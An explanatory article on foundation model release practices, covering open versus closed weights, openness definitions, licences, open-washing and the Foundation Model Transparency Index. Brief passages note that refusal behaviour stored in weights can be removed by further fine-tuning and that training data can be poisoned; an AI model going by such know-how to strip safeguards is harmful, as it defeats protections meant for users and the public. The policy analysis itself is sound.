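# Transparency of foundation models and the debate over open and proprietary release

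## What a foundation model is made of, and how its release became disputed

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data, such as text from much of the public web, that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known examples. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Developers in both groups differ in how much they publish about how they built and tested their models. Since 2019, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether powerful models should be free to download and how much developers should disclose about the ones they keep.

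Developers usually release some parts of a model and withhold others, so the debate over release is hard to follow without knowing what those parts are. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, is a good example. Parameters, also called weights, are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published the model in 2022, and *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) documents nearly every step of the work.

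### The parts of a model

Building a foundation model starts with training data. BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The choice of data greatly affects what the model can do. For example, Le Scao and colleagues got very poor translations from BLOOM between Swahili and Yoruba, which each have fewer than 50,000 tokens in the corpus.

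The code defines the model's architecture and runs the training across many processors. BigScience released its code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Compute is the processor time that training uses. Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, in a supercomputer funded by the French government. A developer can't release compute the way it releases code, but it can disclose how much it used. Training also costs so much that most outsiders could not repeat it even with the data and code.

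Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token. To a sequence *x* of *T* tokens the model assigns the probability

p(x) = p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎),

where x₍<ₜ₎ stands for all the tokens before the *t*-th. The training program runs a stretch of text through the model, looks at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised it. In other words it minimises −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎). BLOOM went through 366 billion tokens this way. The corpus contains only about 341 billion; the team repeated some 25 billion after new research, published in the middle of the run, suggested that large models needed more data than people had thought.

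Training produces a file of weights. BLOOM's 176 billion weights take two bytes each, so the file is roughly 350 gigabytes, and anyone with a large enough disk can copy it. Developers also save copies during training, called checkpoints. BigScience saved one every three hours, mainly because one or two chips failed each week. Outside researchers can use a series of checkpoints to study how a model's abilities develop.

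After pre-training, a model can do little except continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions. BLOOM was trained further on many tasks written out as prompts. This took 13 billion tokens, under 4% of the pre-training total, and the gains levelled off after between 1 and 6 billion tokens. A second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI used this method for GPT-4, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that it made no difference on average to the model's scores on multiple-choice exams, so the ability seemed to come from pre-training.

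That finding is now dated. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, largely reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In its Kimi announcement, Moonshot reported an increase from 55.95% to 61.2% on its own test of long coding jobs. Moonshot has a commercial interest in that result, but an improvement is plausible. This affects what a release contains, because someone who downloads the final weights gets the benefit of the post-training without learning how Moonshot did it.

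Most people use a model only through a product that a company has built around its weights. The product includes standing instructions to the model, filters on requests and answers, search and other tools, monitoring, and accounts that the company can close. A download of the weights includes none of these.

### What an API key allows, and what the weights allow

An API is an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's or a partner's servers. OpenAI (2020) announced its first API, which let customers send text and get text back, steer the model by putting a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own examples. Fine-tuning took place on OpenAI's servers and on its terms. The company reviewed applications before they went live and cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam. It also kept upgrading the models behind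 the API, so customers could not count on the model staying the same.

Someone who holds the weights can, without asking permission, run the model on private hardware, keep confidential data in the building, inspect the network while it runs, and keep using the same version indefinitely. The holder can also fine-tune the model, which costs much less than training from scratch because it starts from the finished weights. A common technique called LoRA can reduce the cost further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them, so that a matrix *W* becomes *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are long, thin matrices. For example, a square matrix of BLOOM's width, 14,336 by 14,336, has about 206 million entries, while *B* and *A* in a rank-16 correction together have about 459,000, or 0.2% as many.

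Users can also change a model's safeguards. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from post-training, so it is stored in the weights, and further training can remove it. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often do this easily. The developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. Hedlin nonetheless wants the United States to release more open-weight models.

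Hardware limits who can use these freedoms. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Webster (2026) estimates in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Many people therefore use large open-weight models through a company's API, though they can choose which company. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models in *The ATOM Report* and found that models with under 10 billion parameters made up around 75% of downloads.

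### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

The public argument began with GPT-2, a model that had 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, and had learned from 8 million web pages. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, and released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model for misleading news stories, impersonation, fake or abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do.

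In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over several months, with time after each to study the effects. Versions with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters came out in February, May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

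OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had already fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse is weak evidence either way, because the fear may have been exaggerated or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. The company admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its reasoning for the last step, releasing the largest model, is stronger. Readers gave that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version's, so the full release seemed to add little to what anyone could already download.

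In 2020, OpenAI abandoned the staged release of weights and offered GPT-3 through an API. It gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and it could respond to misuse of an API but could not take back an open model. The debate has been complicated ever since by the fact that the commercial and safety reasons support the same policy. A company that sells access profits from withholding its weights, which is a reason to check its safety argument independently, though it does not make the argument wrong.

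BigScience built BLOOM because only rich organisations could afford to train large models and most of them did not share the results. Le Scao and colleagues complained that this excluded most researchers from the work. Over 1,200 people registered for the project. Even BigScience released the weights under a licence with 13 restrictions on use.

In February 2023 Meta tried an approach between open and proprietary release. It gave the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download, and Meta had no way of getting them back. The episode showed that a single recipient can end selective sharing. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general download. According to Lambert and Brand, most people in 2023 built on the first two Llama generations and the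 early models of the French company Mistral.

OpenAI became less open that March. It had withheld GPT-2's weights but stated the model's size and described its data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted both, along with the hardware, the amount of compute and the details of the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. From then on, the dispute was about what developers disclosed as well as whether they released the weights. There is a safety case for withholding these details, because a good description helps others build an equally dangerous model. It also helps competitors, and OpenAI did not say which details it was withholding for which reason. The company did plan to share more with third parties who could advise it on the trade-off between these concerns and transparency.

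Until the end of 2024, the leading open-weight models came from America and Europe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the resulting loss in American technology shares at $1 trillion. R1 was a less sudden advance than the market reaction suggested. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open model had already passed the best American one in December 2024, with DeepSeek's previous model, V3. Chinese models also overtook American ones in downloads in summer 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. These counts include automated requests and miss copies that companies make internally, so they are a rough guide to use.

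### Who releases what in December 2026

The strongest models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 3 December with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level the closed models had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323.

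Results on single tests are more uneven. When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo on 1 December, it also published scores for rival models. Those below are the percentages of tasks each model solved at the first attempt on a software-engineering test (DeepSWE) and a set of scientific tasks (Terminal-Bench Science).

| Model | Developer | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | closed | 75.2 | 70.2 |
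| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | open | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | open | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai, China | open | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | open | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | open | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | open | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The best open-weight model outscores every closed model on DeepSWE, but scores half as high as Fable 5.2 on the scientific tasks. Amazon, which sells access to Ergo, ran most of these tests itself. Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests but loses to it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the private tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. Ergo may do better on them because other developers tuned their models to the public tests, but it may also be because Amazon's tests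 resemble the work it built Ergo to do.

Some companies have both open and closed models. OpenAI, for instance, has published the weights of a weaker series called GPT-OSS. Companies can also release a model's weights and still sell access to it. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists its price as $10 per million tokens of output. Amazon offers Ergo both as a download and through its cloud service. Nvidia, which sells the chips that open-weight models run on, has lobbied for these models, and *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that wider use of them means more sales for the company.

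Webster suggests further motives for Chinese start-ups. An open release attracts investors and talent, and a company short of chips has trouble serving many users while it trains its next model, so it loses less by letting others run the current one. Alibaba, which is not a start-up, makes Qwen, the most widely used family of all. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), 44% of 2026 research papers that worked with a single model family used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. The Chinese government could stop these companies' open releases, and in Webster's reading it has not yet decided how to weigh openness against control.

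## Open weights, open source and proprietary models

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has to decide whether to publish the data and code, and on what legal terms. People tend to call the result "open" whatever the developer decides, so users learn little from the word alone. Researchers and standards bodies tried to define the term precisely in 2023 and 2024. The Open Source Initiative wrote a pass-or-fail test, Irene Solaiman proposed a scale of access, and a group led by people at the Linux Foundation graded releases by how complete they are.

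### The Open Source AI Definition

The term "open source" comes from software, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a standards body, has maintained its definition for nearly three decades. An open-source program comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. There was no settled equivalent of that form for AI models, because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. After two years of work with volunteers, OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

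The Open Source AI Definition rests on four freedoms, which ADMIN's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* quotes. People may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without modifications. The Open Source Initiative's commentary, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists what a developer has to publish to make this possible: the weights, the training code, the code that turned raw data into tokens, and all the training data it can legally share.

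How much of the data a developer must share under OSI's definition depends on the law. The developer must share any data that anyone may copy and pass on. For data that others can inspect online or obtain, perhaps for a fee, it must give full details of where to find them. For data it cannot share at all, such as medical records, it must describe what they are and how it collected them, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. OSI calls this documentation "data information".

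Critics find this too weak. On the day of the release, BigDATAwire (2024) called the lack of a requirement for open data a gap that would eventually need filling. Some open-data advocates see the rule itself as "open-washing", or passing off a closed product as open, according to *MusGO* (2025), a framework for judging the openness of music models. They have a good case, because nobody can rerun the training from a description of the data or search it for a particular book or test question. The developer also makes the first judgement about which data it can legally share, and a developer that fears copyright suits or competitors has a strong reason to decide that it can share very little. OSI will not catch this because it does not review individual models.

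The Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejects the comparison between a model's training data and a program's source code. People who modify a trained model usually start from the weights, and OSI's volunteers concluded that the training and data-processing code mattered more for this than the data. OSI also argues that requiring developers to release training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Developers can often legally train on data that they may not redistribute, and even "public domain" means different things in different countries, so open-source developers would have much less data to use than proprietary ones.

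This reply is convincing for the freedoms to modify and share a model, which people can do without the original data. It is weaker for the freedom to study, because understanding why a model behaves as it does often requires seeing its training data. In practice, the definition is still strict. When the volunteers tested it, the models that passed were Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and only T5 came from a large company, Google. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral all failed.

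### Solaiman's gradient of release

A pass-or-fail test of openness puts Llama 2 in the same category as GPT-4, although people can download only Llama 2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels by how much access they give. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
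| Fully closed | nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | more of the system at each stage | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | use through a website or app | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | requests from their own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | the weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

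The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit and study the system, and the less control the developer has over what people do with it. A developer can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to people it approves, which Solaiman calls gating. She considers gating unreliable for downloads, as the 2023 LLaMA leak confirmed. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

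Solaiman further divides the parts of a release by what outsiders can do with them. Training data and test results help people assess a model's risks, while training code and settings help them build a copy. A developer might want to publish one set and not the other, which a single scale cannot show.

The scale has a few other weaknesses. Staged release is really a schedule, since GPT-2 ended up downloadable. Solaiman places each system by how its developer first released it. The scale also doesn't account for licences, so BLOOM is at the fully open end despite the restrictions in its licence.

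### The classes of the Model Openness Framework

Licences are central to *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024). The paper criticises the use of "openness" to mean both how much a developer releases and what the licence allows. It calls the first "completeness" and keeps "openness" for the second. The framework lists 17 components of a model, a few of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes, each including everything in the class below.

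- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card describing the model and a data card summarising its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I, Open Science, adds a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints.

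Every required component must have an open licence except the raw training datasets, which can have any licence or none. If the weights have use restrictions, the release gets no class, and White and colleagues call it "source-available". They therefore count GPT-J as open and BLOOM as source-available.

As a result, BLOOM gets no class despite its thorough documentation, while a model released with only the Class III items under Apache 2.0 counts as open. That makes sense for a company that wants to know whether it may build on a model, but much less sense for a researcher who wants to know how it was made. White and colleagues defend the strictness by pointing out that software has always been either open source or not.

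OSI's definition falls between Class II and Class I. Unlike Class II, it requires developers to release their data-preparation code and any data they can legally share. It does not require the complete datasets or intermediate checkpoints that Class I requires.

### What licences permit and forbid

A licence is the owner's permission to use a work, with any conditions the owner attaches. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, so users could not be sure what they were allowed to do.

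MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard open-source licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence terms. White and colleagues think these licences suit weights badly because the licences are for software and weights are data. They recommend licences written for open data, and warn that a developer could otherwise try to charge royalties once its model was in wide use. Nobody has tested this in court. OSI takes no position on whether copyright applies to weights, so it requires an explicit assurance that they are freely available.

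Meta's licence for Llama let people build commercial products on the models under certain conditions. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* lists a threshold of monthly active users, an annex on acceptable use and rules for redistribution. Companies with more users than the threshold have to negotiate their own terms. The conditions conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so neither OSI nor White and colleagues accept Llama 2 as open source.

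BLOOM's Responsible AI Licence conflicts with the same freedom, but its aim is to prevent harm. It requires people who generate text to disclose that a machine wrote it, whereas Llama 2's licence only forbids them to present it as human writing. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) call Llama 2's rule a much lower bar, because people can comply by saying nothing.

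American and Chinese companies have partly swapped positions on licensing since then. DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3 but MIT for R1, and many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in 2026 Google and Meta switched to Apache 2.0 while the leading Chinese developers became more restrictive. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from anyone who runs or fine-tunes the model as a service for others. MiniMax M3's licence requires one from companies above a revenue threshold and also prohibits some uses.

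Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, whose weights it published in August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* finds that the new licence follows MIT almost word for word, apart from one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use of GLM-5.3 if it sells others access to a model, for running or fine-tuning it, and its group has revenue of more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to companies that build the model into specific features of a product, or that only pass requests on to a model hosted elsewhere.

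For nearly everyone else, the licence works like MIT. It still fails OSI's test, because some users need permission that Z.ai can refuse. Brand and Lambert add that the English text does not define "affiliates", so a company may not know whether the condition applies to it. The condition seems weak as a security measure, because a criminal can download the weights without any review. It does cover the large cloud companies, which could undercut Z.ai's own sales of access, so a commercial motive is likely. Z.ai put a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under plain MIT. By 2 September people had downloaded the smaller model 441,348 times, compared with 94,403 for the full model, although its size probably explains much of the difference.

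### Five models compared

The table below compares what the developers of five models released. Llama 2 represents Meta's older models because OSI's volunteers examined it, as did Liesenfeld and Dingemanse.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Training code | Intermediate checkpoints | Paper | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (Ai2) | yes | yes | yes | yes | detailed technical report | Apache 2.0 |
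| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | no | no | no | covers methods, not data | MIT |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | on request | no | no | no | few details on data | Meta's own, with user threshold |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | yes | no | none on model card | no | report on the earlier GLM-5 | MIT plus one condition |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | no | no | no | no | system card | none for the weights |

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, also published the training logs of OLMo 3, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The *OLMo* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database at Radboud University in the Netherlands, links to the datasets. DeepSeek disclosed much less about R1. The index's *DeepSeek R1* entry records only that the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains how to run the model but doesn't describe its training data. GLM-5.3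 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose data Z.ai hadn't disclosed either, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, generally keep the weights of their most advanced models closed.

OLMo 3 meets all three standards. An earlier OLMo passed OSI's trial, and OLMo 3 has the main components of White and colleagues' Class I and would fall at the fully open end of Solaiman's scale. Claude Fable 5.2 fails OSI's test, does not qualify for any of White and colleagues' classes, and counts as API access on Solaiman's scale.

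The three models in between all fall into Solaiman's "downloadable" category, and none is open source by OSI's definition, though for different reasons. DeepSeek-R1 has an acceptable licence but lacks the training code and data information. Their licences alone would disqualify GLM-5.3 and Llama 2. None of the three qualifies for any class in White and colleagues' framework. R1 misses even Class III, which requires a data card, because DeepSeek published almost nothing about its data. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who work on the European index, call DeepSeek's models "open weights" at best.

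A release can be incomplete even under an open source licence. Meta released its Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK, who praised the "true open source licence" but pointed out that the model was not fully open source because Meta had released only the weights.

### The charge of open-washing

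Meta had been less careful with its wording in 2023, when it announced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider this a typical case of open-washing. A company publishes the weights, the part of a model that people find hardest to interpret, and gets credit for openness without exposing its data or training methods to scrutiny. It often announces the model in a blog post with a table of test scores, which looks scientific but has not been peer-reviewed.

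They compare open-washing to what happened with fair-trade coffee, where large companies joined the movement and then diluted its standards. They also argue that open-washing draws attention and funding away from small groups that release everything, and misleads researchers who expect to inspect a model's components. The open-source label also has legal value, since the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties.

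To test such claims, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse score each model on 14 dimensions. Five concern the availability of data, weights and training code, six concern documentation, and three concern access, which includes the licence. A dimension earns 1 if it is open, ½ if it is partly open and 0 if it is closed, so a model's total is

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₄, where each sᵢ is 0, ½ or 1.

The weights of the base model and of the finished model count as separate dimensions, so a developer that opened both and did nothing else would score 2 out of 14. Each judgement links to public evidence, and anyone can propose a correction.

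A 2024 study scored 40 text generators whose makers called them open. OLMo, BLOOMZ (a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions) and LLM360's AmberChat came near the top. For roughly the bottom third, the developers had released the weights and little else. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were all in the lower ranks.

The survey grew into the European Open Source AI Index, which had 123 entries on 27 August 2026. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, came first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. OpenAI's GPT-OSS was 61st, DeepSeek-R1 66th, Llama 4 86th and Z.ai's GLM 88th, based on GLM-5 rather than GLM-5.3. Alibaba's popular Qwen was 118th. Large gaps in rank are more informative than gaps of a few places, which mean little because many models probably tie.

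Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which researchers also have to assess from several kinds of evidence. The result depends on how they combine that evidence. Their 2024 paper weights all dimensions equally, so a packaged release in a software repository scores as much as publishing all the base model's training data. The scoring guide, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, also has separate dimensions for a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper, which favours academic groups. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other weightings are possible and that companies will lobby for the ones that suit them.

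A different method gave similar results at the top. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, scores licences and disclosure separately in its own index. OLMo led the first results with 89 points (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company found that open weights were common but developers released their data and methods much more rarely. It gave GPT-OSS as an example of a model with an Apache 2.0 licence and very little other disclosure.

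There is good evidence that many models marketed as open source are only open-weight. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also claim that companies are vague about their data in order to avoid lawsuits and regulation. This is plausible, but their scores cannot establish it because they record only what a company withheld, not why.

### Whether weights are enough

Many users do not mind if a model is only partly open. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. When judging a model, its members cared more about usefulness and independence than about formal definitions. The study concludes that partly open releases can still support a good deal of innovation, and that critics who look only at definitions may miss this. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age* reports a similar view from a June 2026 workshop on open source, where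 participants thought open weights were fine for a large share of applications, even if users could not see the training data.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA are satisfied with open weights alone, and Qwen's popularity supports their view. Qwen is near the bottom of the European index, yet researchers use it more than any other open-weight family, which suggests that even researchers can often manage with just the weights. However, the r/LocalLLaMA members had already chosen to run models at home, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of what an auditor or a regulator needs.

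The reply also does little to rebut the charge of open-washing, because Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to what companies call their models, and even a very useful model can have a misleading name. *Open AI in the Wild* accepts that the term "open source" needs protection from misuse. How much the missing parts matter depends on the user. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers needs only the weights and a suitable licence. A researcher who wants to know whether test questions were in a model's training data needs that data, which Ai2 published for OLMo but Alibaba did not publish for Qwen.

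## What transparency means and how the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures it

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) defines transparency as public access to information and openness as public access to at least a model's weights. A developer can make a model more transparent without making it more open, for example by checking whether test questions were in the training data and publishing the result but not the data. The index scores large AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main model, and some companies that release their weights score poorly.

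### Open weights with little information, and the reverse

The 2025 index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and releasing a model's weights satisfies only one of them. Companies satisfy nearly all the others by disclosing information, little of which anyone could work out from the weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models examined, and they scored 32, 31 and 26. Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, scored 72 for Palmyra X5, whose weights it has not released.

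Of the index's 20 indicators on training data, DeepSeek met five and Writer met twelve. The *Writer Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the size of Writer's training data (about 4 trillion tokens of text, plus images and scanned documents). It also gives the share of each main language, from 82% for English to 1.7% for Arabic, and names the tool used to identify the languages. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the size of DeepSeek's corpus but not the shares of languages, the largest datasets or the name of any web crawler.

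DeepSeek's release is still easier to check than Writer's answers. Anyone with the hardware can run R1 and compare its weights with what DeepSeek published about the architecture, while readers have to trust Writer's figures.

### Who needs the information

When the index began, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) listed four groups, each with different needs, that suffer when developers disclose little: businesses, academics, policymakers and consumers.

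To interpret a model's test score, researchers need the code and prompts used in the test, because small details of the set-up can change the result. They need some measure of how much the test overlaps with the training data. Researchers who study a closed model also want to know whether the developer offers them free credits to use it.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks. It needs a change log and a versioning policy from the developer, or an update may alter its product without warning. It may also want to know whether the developer serves a quantized model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save money and may give slightly different answers.

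Regulators want information on matters such as energy use, labour practices, bias and copyright. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, told Stanford HAI that without transparency "regulators can't even pose the right questions". Authors, publishers and website owners want to know whether a developer used their work and how to keep its crawler away. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that outsiders can hardly judge which copyrighted works went into a model when they know so little about its data. Large sums depend on such judgments. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic.

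Members of the public may want to know whether a company trains on their conversations and what happens if they ask it to delete those conversations. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, did not explain whether such a request also removes the data from the training corpus. People harmed by a model also need to know where to complain.

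One document rarely serves all these readers, which is partly why the index has so many separate indicators. A list of datasets, for example, is useful to a researcher or a publisher but nearly useless to someone worried about their chat history.

### What disclosure costs the developer

Developers most often object that disclosure would help their competitors. In 2025, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence, calling the information proprietary and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google declined to disclose information for 30 questions but gave more specific reasons for some. For example, it argued that competitors could work out its approach by combining the number of calculations used in training with the number of parameters and a summary of the data.

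There is something to Google's argument. Writer estimates its own training compute with a standard rule,

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters active at a time and *T* is the number of training tokens. Anyone who knows two of these quantities can calculate the third, so a company that publishes its compute and the size of its data has also roughly published the size of its model. Writer and IBM disclosed all three. However, their models took far less compute than the leading ones, and they may have had less to lose, so their example doesn't show that disclosure would be cheap for Google.

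The trade-secret argument is much weaker for many other indicators. A rival learns nothing about training methods from a crawler's name or a whistleblower policy. According to Stanford HAI, the index's designers tried to choose questions that mostly do not conflict with competition, privacy or security. When a developer gives one blanket reason for 27 refusals, readers cannot tell which of those disclosures would actually harm it.

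Disclosure can also expose companies to lawsuits, a concern they have less reason to publicize. Wan and colleagues think that copyright suits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that publishing test results on a model's risks could make it easier for injured customers to sue. Disclosure that exposes a developer to a copyright suit benefits data owners with good claims, but a developer that has done nothing unlawful may still fear the expense of defending itself. Contracts can also forbid disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM licenses data from a company called Webhose and is not allowed to reveal the terms of payment.

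Google also cited security. Someone who knew where Google got its training data could plant harmful text there, an attack known as data poisoning, and detailed technical figures could help an attacker reverse-engineer the model. These risks depend on how much detail the developer gives. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Google and Anthropic, described their protections against theft of the weights. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can describe such measures in general terms with little or no loss of security.

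Finally, answering 100 questions takes staff time, since the answers are spread across several teams and lawyers may have to approve them. One company declined to take part in 2025 because its team was too busy. The work is a burden for a small company, but two of the three highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, were start-ups, while Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Another company said that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses, but all three top scorers sell to businesses.

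### Seeing, understanding and controlling

Even complete disclosure might achieve less than its supporters hope. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the common assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. They trace the history of this ideal of transparency and describe ten limitations. They also ask whether anyone can ever open a "black box", and whether that would be enough.

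The objection applies well to foundation models. Anyone can look at R1's weights, but nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer just by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. Knowing about a company's policy also does not give users control over it. Someone who learns that a chatbot company trains on conversations can stop using the chatbot, but usually has no say in the policy. *Transparent to whom* (2018) adds that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine what the organisation behind it has disclosed.

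The index's designers call transparency a first step towards responsible conduct, and they score only disclosure. A company that admits it doesn't pay its data workers a living wage still gets the point for disclosing it. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who take a high score as a sign of good behaviour.

Publicity may change what companies do. Bommasani and colleagues cite two audits of face-recognition systems. The first found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. The second, a year later, found that those three companies had reduced the differences considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had differences about as large as those in the first audit. These results support the idea that companies respond when someone examines them publicly by name, but they are suggestive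 at best because the audits covered so few systems, and the auditors measured the harm themselves instead of relying on disclosures.

### How the index arrives at a score

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and published new editions in May 2024 and December 2025. Some of them have industry ties, which the 2025 paper lists. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, a company that sells computing services for open models. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, and a colleague reviewed his work.

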